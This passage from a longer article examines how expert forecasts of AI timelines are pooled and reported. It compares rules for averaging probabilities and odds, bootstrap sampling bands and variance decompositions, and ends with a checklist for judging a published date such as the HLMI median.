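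Tidwell also found that gamma curves fitted people's answers more closely than one-parameter exponential curves but forecast less well, probably because the gamma's extra flexibility let it follow noise in the answers. Adamczewski's exact-fit curves follow the answers even more closely, so they may represent respondents' views better without forecasting better.

The methods differed most when an event happened long after the last date that forecasters were asked about. Tidwell warns that forecasts this far out depend heavily on the model and may not represent what the crowd believes. This warning applies to the published FAOL date, which also falls long after the last date that forecasters were asked about.

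The AI surveys allow a small comparison on one resolved milestone, the Atari task, which Zhang and colleagues count as achieved in March 2020, when DeepMind published Agent57. The raw answers from 2016 gave a date of about 2026, already too late, and the median of gamma parameters gave a date seven years later than that. For poker, the same rule gave mid-2021, two years after an AI system beat top players.

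The total number of milestones reached was closer to the forecast. The 2016 respondents expected 3.92 milestones by January 2022, and two had happened. The 2019 respondents expected 1.65, and one had happened. Neither difference is statistically significant, but the 95% intervals were wide (1 to 7 and 0 to 4), so only a very bad forecast would have failed this test.

### The record of the odds rule

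The best evidence for the geometric mean of odds comes from forecasting tournaments and websites, where people answer many yes-or-no questions that resolve soon. *Combining Multiple Probability Predictions Using a Simple Logit Model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used forecasts from about 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds beat the mean and the median, and an extremized version did better still.

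On about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, the odds rule had a Brier score of 0.130, the median 0.134 and the mean 0.138. Extremizing didn't help there. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved the odds rule's score to 0.116, a larger gain than the gap between the best and worst of the three rules.

A simulation described in the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* suggests why the odds rule does well on such questions. In the simulation, the true probability of an event drifts over time, and each expert sees it at a random moment. Experts who see it later know more, and their probabilities tend to be closer to 0% or 100%. More extreme forecasts therefore tend to be better informed, and the odds rule gives them more influence. It beat the plain average across a wide range of settings.

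Forecasting groups have carried the rule over to AI timelines. Samotsvety (2022), a group known for its success on short-term questions, dropped the most extreme forecast at each end and took the geometric mean of odds of the rest. This gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. In the next round, which Yagudin, Mann and Sempere (2023), in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*, report, eight members forecast when an AI would pass a demanding version of the Turing test:

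| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest forecast | 20% to 40% | 44% to 75% | 67% to 93% |
| Mean of probabilities | 31% | 63% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 30% | 63% | 82% |

The two rules agree to within a percentage point, because nobody gave a very low or very high probability. Samotsvety's choice of rule had almost no effect on its forecast, so even a perfect forecast would not be evidence for the odds rule.

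The 90% date is less stable. Averaging the members' 90% years gives 2164. A commenter, David Atkinson, fitted a gamma curve to each member's answers, pooled the curves by the odds rule and got 2104. The pooling rule explains only part of that 60-year gap. Two of the eight members named no 90% year, because they thought the chance that AGI would ever arrive was only 80% to 90%. Averaging the years leaves them out, while fitting gamma curves treats them as certain that AGI will arrive eventually.

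In its review of AI timelines, Epoch AI pooled five judgment-based forecasts, including Samotsvety's and ESPAI's, by a weighted geometric mean of odds, and pooled the results of forecasting models by a weighted average of probabilities. Using different rules for the two groups makes sense if the models rest on rival assumptions, of which at most one is roughly right. For the judgment-based forecasts, the geometric mean of odds gives a 57% chance by 2050 and 88% by 2100. Averaging the probabilities with the same weights would give 57% and 85%.

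### When an extreme answer deserves weight

The rules' results differ much more on ESPAI's answers, many of which are near 0% or 100%. The choice of rule there depends on whether an extreme answer shows knowledge or overconfidence.

Two examples from the comments on *Average probabilities, not log odds* show that the forecasts alone aren't enough to choose between the plain average and the odds rule. In the first, nine people put the chance of winning a lottery at 1 in 100 million and a tenth says 1 in 10. The plain average is about 1%, which is absurd, while the odds rule gives roughly 1 in 20 million. In the second, ten people estimate the chance of catching, within a year, a virus that contains a particular genetic sequence. Nine reason from the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up, finds that every known variant of the COVID-19 virus contains it, and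 says 1 in 10. The odds rule again gives roughly 1 in 20 million, which is far too low given what the tenth person found.

Some ESPAI respondents may be like the tenth person in either example, and the survey doesn't collect records of past accuracy that could identify them. Samotsvety drops the highest and lowest forecasts, which works for a small group, but doing the same with 1,714 people would remove very few of the extreme answers.

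Grilo (2025), in *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, discusses Adamczewski's merged curve, in which at least a quarter of respondents give full automation a 100% chance of happening by 2103. A commenter objected that people so certain hardly seem like experts. Grilo agreed that 100% was too high and attributed it to overconfidence.

Some of that certainty comes from the fitted curves, though. If someone gives 2050 as their 90% year, the fitted curve supplies the remaining ten percentage points. Whether the curve reaches 99% or 99.99% by 2103 hardly affects an average of probabilities, but it changes the odds used in the odds rule by a factor of about a hundred. Numbers that no respondent gave would therefore strongly influence the result, which is a better reason to avoid the odds rule here than any general argument about experts.

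The odds rule also treats periods inconsistently. Suppose three experts divide their probability between "before 2040", "2040 to 2060" and "after 2060". Each gives 50% to a different period and 25% to each of the other two. Every period receives the same set of probabilities, so each should get a third. Pooling the odds at 2040 and at 2060 gives cumulative probabilities of 32.5% and 67.5%, which leaves 35% for the middle period. Pooling the odds for the middle period directly gives 32.5%. The discrepancy is small here, but the plain average avoids it.

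### How much carries over to AI timelines

The comparison of economists' forecasts was mostly about how wide the pooled curve should be. When people's forecasts are roughly symmetrical, the median stays about the same whichever pooling rule is used. Timelines answers are heavily skewed, so the choice of rule moves the median too, as it did for Ana, Ben and Cleo. A rule that gives the right width for inflation could still put the HLMI date decades too late.

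The time horizons are also very different. Yagudin and colleagues note that Samotsvety's record comes mostly from questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within 12 months. Hadshar finds limited evidence that superforecasters' accuracy extends to technical subjects like AI or to long-range forecasts. Some of the superforecasters' 2022 predictions about growth in the computing power used to train AI have already proved wrong, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*. These doubts about the forecasters also apply to the pooling rules, because a rule that suits well-informed people on short-range questions may not suit them on long-range ones.

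Shared information makes it hard to judge how wide the pooled forecast should be. In the model with personal and shared errors, analysts can estimate the personal part from how much respondents disagree, but they can't estimate the shared part this way. If most researchers have misjudged the pace of progress in the same direction, perhaps because they read the same papers, the spread of their answers won't show it. The best pooling rule depends on how far respondents have allowed for that shared error, so collecting more answers won't identify the best rule.

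The arrival or non-arrival of HLMI will provide very little evidence about which pooling rule forecasts better. Suppose one rule gives HLMI a 20% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%. If HLMI arrives by then, the evidence favours the first rule by only 2 to 1. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 9 to 8.

The narrower tasks offer more outcomes, and Zhang and colleagues plan to score the forecasts as more of them resolve. Someone could pool the original answers under each rule and compare the results with a proper score. But the tasks aren't independent, because faster progress in AI brings most of them forward together. If n outcomes all have correlation ρ with each other, they provide as much information about the average error as

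n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 30 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. In a decade of fast progress, whichever rule gives the earliest dates will tend to win on most tasks, whatever its merits.

An analyst could partly correct for this by multiplying the time to each of a rule's dates by one factor, chosen to fit the outcomes, before scoring the rule. The score would then test how well the rule forecasts differences in timing between tasks. But the HLMI date probably depends mostly on the overall pace of progress, which the corrected score would not test.

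## Reporting the spread as well as the date

No track record shows which pooling rule gives the best HLMI date, so readers need to know how much spread lies behind the date a survey publishes. Part of the spread is each respondent's own uncertainty. For example, one person might give HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years and a 90% chance within 50. Another part is disagreement between respondents. The rest is sampling error, because the average would have been slightly different if other researchers had answered the email. Of the three, only sampling error reliably shrinks as more people answer.

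Charts often use similar-looking bars or bands for different kinds of spread. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues put a band of sampling error around the HLMI curve. For the narrower milestones, they drew bars from the 25% year to the 75% year of each pooled curve, which they describe in the caption as showing respondents' uncertainty, not estimation uncertainty. But the bars also include disagreement among respondents, because the pooled curves are averages. If every respondent were certain of the year but their years ranged from 2030 to 2060, the bar would still be long.

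### Resampling the respondents

The band around the HLMI curve comes from a bootstrap, which uses the people who answered as a stand-in for everyone who could have. For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues resampled respondents 10,000 times. The procedure goes like this:

1. Fit a curve to each respondent's answers.
2. Pick respondents at random, putting each one back before the next pick, until the new sample is as large as the original. Some people appear several times, and about 37% don't appear at all.
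3. Average the curves in the new sample.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 thousands of times.
5. At each year, sort the averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% band.

Each pick takes a person with all three of their answers, because those answers are related. Someone who gives HLMI a high chance within 10 years also gives it a high chance within 40. Treating the answers as independent would triple the apparent sample size and make the band too narrow.

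Suppose five people put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, which average 50%. One new sample might be 5%, 20%, 20%, 50% and 95%, with an average of 38%. Another might average 68%. If s is the standard deviation of people's probabilities (34 percentage points here) and n is the number of people, the band extends about 1.96 × s / √n on either side of the average. The table keeps the same mix of opinions and changes only the number of people:

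| Respondents | Individual answers | 95% band for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% to 95% | about 20% to 80% |
| 100 | 5% to 95% | about 43% to 57% |
| 1,714 (as for HLMI in 2023) | 5% to 95% | about 48% to 52% |

Since probabilities lie between 0% and 100%, s can't exceed 50 points. With 1,714 people, the band therefore extends at most about 2.4 points either way, however much they disagree. The 2022 survey had 461 HLMI respondents, so its band would have been nearly twice as wide for the same spread of opinion. Grace and colleagues warn in a caption that the thinner 2023 band reflects the larger sample and doesn't mean respondents' predictions had converged.

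A narrow band for the probability can still leave a wide range for the date. If the pooled curves flatten steadily after 50%, lowering the HLMI curve by 2.4 points would delay its 50% date by at most about five years. For FAOL, with 774 respondents, the band could extend up to 3.5 points, and the true figure is probably not far below that because so many fitted probabilities are near 0% or 100%. The abstract gives the FAOL date as 2116 with no interval, but lowering the curve by 3.5 points could delay that date by as much as 85 years because the curve is almost flat there.

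Sampling error also matters more in small groups. Grace and colleagues cite the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 15 experts on existential risk gave a median chance of 4.75% that AI causes human extinction by 2100, with a bootstrapped 95% interval of 1.9% to 14%.

The bootstrap band doesn't account for how the views of people who never answered might differ. In 2023, people at 15% of the 18,459 working email addresses responded. Researchers with 1,000 or more citations responded at 69% of the overall rate, though Grace and colleagues found no evidence of strong participation bias. The band also leaves out the effects of question framing. The two framings of the HLMI question gave 50% dates 17 years apart, a much larger gap than the sampling error.

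### Shading the middle half

Adamczewski replaced the bootstrap band with one that shows how much the experts disagree. At each year, the new band runs from the 25th to the 75th percentile of the individual curves. One reason for the change is that casual readers may mistake a 95% bootstrap band for the range that contains 95% of experts, which would cover almost the entire plot. Adamczewski also tried the middle 80% and the middle 70%, but found them too wide to be informative.

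The band around the merged 2023 curve runs from 1% to 60% for 2048 and from 25% to 100% for 2103. So a quarter of respondents put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%.

Some of that width comes from combining differently worded questions, but answers to a single question also vary widely. Among people asked directly for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, the 15th percentile was 4% and the 85th was 75%. Automation of the retail salesperson's job is expected much sooner, yet when people were asked directly for the chance of it by 2043, the middle half of answers ran from 30% to 90%.

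The edges of a shaded band may not match any one person's forecast, since different people can be at the 25th percentile in different years. The band also can't show whether respondents have split into opposing groups. A band from near 0% to near 100% could mean two such groups, or a quarter of people at each extreme and the rest spread evenly between them. Adamczewski's histograms for single years distinguish the two cases.

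### Splitting the spread into uncertainty and disagreement

The earlier equation for the variance of the mean of probabilities is called the law of total variance, and it shows how much of a pooled curve's spread comes from each source. Suppose Pat's forecast has an average arrival time of 20 years and a standard deviation of 10, while Quinn's has an average of 40 and a standard deviation of 20. The average of their pooled curve is 30 years. Each person's contribution to the pooled variance is their own variance plus the squared distance from their average to 30:

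Pat: 10² + (20 − 30)² = 200

Quinn: 20² + (40 − 30)² = 500

The pooled variance is the average of these, 350. Pat's and Quinn's own uncertainty accounts for (100 + 400) / 2 = 250 of it, or 71%. Their disagreement, which is the distance between their averages, accounts for the other 100, or 29%.

This split can mislead when a few forecasts give very late dates. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, the forecasters' own uncertainty accounts for about 65% of the variance, but nearly all of that comes from Cleo's forecast. If one person answers "never", the variance can't be calculated.

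Applying the same law to a single year avoids both problems, because by then the event either has or hasn't happened. If pᵢ is each person's probability for that year and p̄ is the average, then

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of the pᵢ

For the five people in the bootstrap example, this gives 0.25 = 0.133 + 0.117, so disagreement accounts for 47% of the variance. For people asked directly for the chance of HLMI within 20 years, a similar calculation using straight lines between the published percentiles gives a share of roughly 40%.

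Murphy and colleagues use the law for LEAP's forecasts of amounts. Across all the questions in the first three waves that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variance came from experts' own uncertainty and 51% from disagreement. They also report ranges that show the two sources separately. These are the results for the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, for which the median forecast was 18%:

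| Range | Result | Source of the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | 7.3% to 34.6% | Uncertainty and disagreement |
| Middle half of experts' median forecasts | 9% to 30% | Disagreement |
| Median 25% quantile to median 75% quantile | 9% to 28% | Own uncertainty |

The last two ranges are almost the same, but they measure different things. If every expert had given the same forecast, the range for disagreement would have shrunk to a single point, while the range for the experts' own uncertainty could still have been 9% to 28%.

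For this question, each forecaster's own uncertainty accounted for 65% of the variance in forecasts for 2025 but only 53% for 2030, so disagreement between forecasters grew faster than their own uncertainty over the longer horizon. These shares depend on the fitted distributions, so Murphy and colleagues also give the two ranges that need no fitting.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, divide the variance further. They asked economists and other groups to forecast the US economy, both overall and under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Each person also gave a probability for each scenario. For the variance calculation, the analysts combined the slow and moderate scenarios. The economists' results were:

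| Source of the variance | GDP growth, 2030 | Labour force participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty within scenarios | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement within scenarios | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Own uncertainty about the scenario | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about the scenario | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Karger and colleagues conclude that economists disagree mainly about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will progress. The bottom row can mislead, though, because it depends on how much outcomes differ between scenarios as well as on how much people disagree about each scenario's chances. Economists' median forecast for GDP growth in 2030 was 3.3% under rapid progress and 2.5% overall, so even strong disagreement about the chance of rapid progress would add little to the variance. Karger and colleagues also acknowledge that two people may imagine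 different AI capabilities under the same scenario.

Disagreement accounts for about 16% of the variance in the GDP forecasts, compared with about half in LEAP. One possible reason is that forecasters can all anchor on the long historical record of GDP growth. HLMI has no such record, so LEAP's questions are probably the better comparison for it.

### What other writers quote

Adamczewski checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey's preprint. Seven reported a result for HLMI or FAOL, six of them for HLMI only and one for both. Of the other thirteen, eleven gave no numbers, one gave only the risk of extinction, and one gave results for two narrow tasks.

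With only seven works, the true share reporting only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%, even if the seven were a random sample of the citing works that report either result. They weren't a random sample, since the articles were taken in Google Scholar's order and all 20 dated from 2024. Still, the preference for HLMI is unlikely to come from FAOL being hard to find, because the abstract of the journal version gives the 10% and 50% dates for both. The abstract gives no date for a probability above 50% for either, and no measure of how much respondents disagreed about timing.

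Adamczewski recommends never reducing the result to the 50% year alone, and suggests wordings of several lengths. The table compares two common kinds of summary with paraphrases of two of these suggestions:

| Wording | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Experts expect human-level AI by 2047. | That 2047 is only an even chance, what the event is, and how wide the spread is |
| AI researchers give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047. | That the 50% is an average, and what the rest of the curve looks like |
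| Experts think full automation is 20% likely by 2048 and 80% likely by 2103. | How much the experts disagree |
| The same, adding that the middle half gave 1% to 60% for 2048 and 25% to 100% for 2103. | How much the answers depend on the question's wording |

Adamczewski's shortest suggestion is that experts think full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This range is better than a single year, but it overstates how much the experts agree. The median curve rises by 60 percentage points over that period, yet the typical respondent may have given the period a probability much lower than 60%. Adamczewski also concedes that "the median expert thinks" is a simplification, since nobody answered a question about 2048 or 2103.

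For HLMI alone, a writer could report more fully that the average probability reaches 20% by 2031, 50% by 2047 and 80% by 2110 if science continues undisrupted. The writer could add that the middle 70% of people asked directly about the next 20 years gave probabilities from 4% to 75%.

### A checklist for an aggregate date

To judge a published date, a reader needs:

- the full definition of the event, with any conditions such as undisrupted science
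- the number of people who answered that question, and the survey's response rate
- the date under each question framing separately
- the number of answers the analysts deleted, and how they treated "never"
- the family of fitted curves, and whether the date falls after the last year the questions covered
- the pooling rule
- an early and a late point on the pooled curve, such as the 20% and 80% years
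- the range of individual probabilities for one or two fixed years, with a histogram if opinion splits into camps
- the sampling error of the date itself, with a label that distinguishes it from disagreement
- for a comparison with an earlier survey, both dates recalculated with the same method and code
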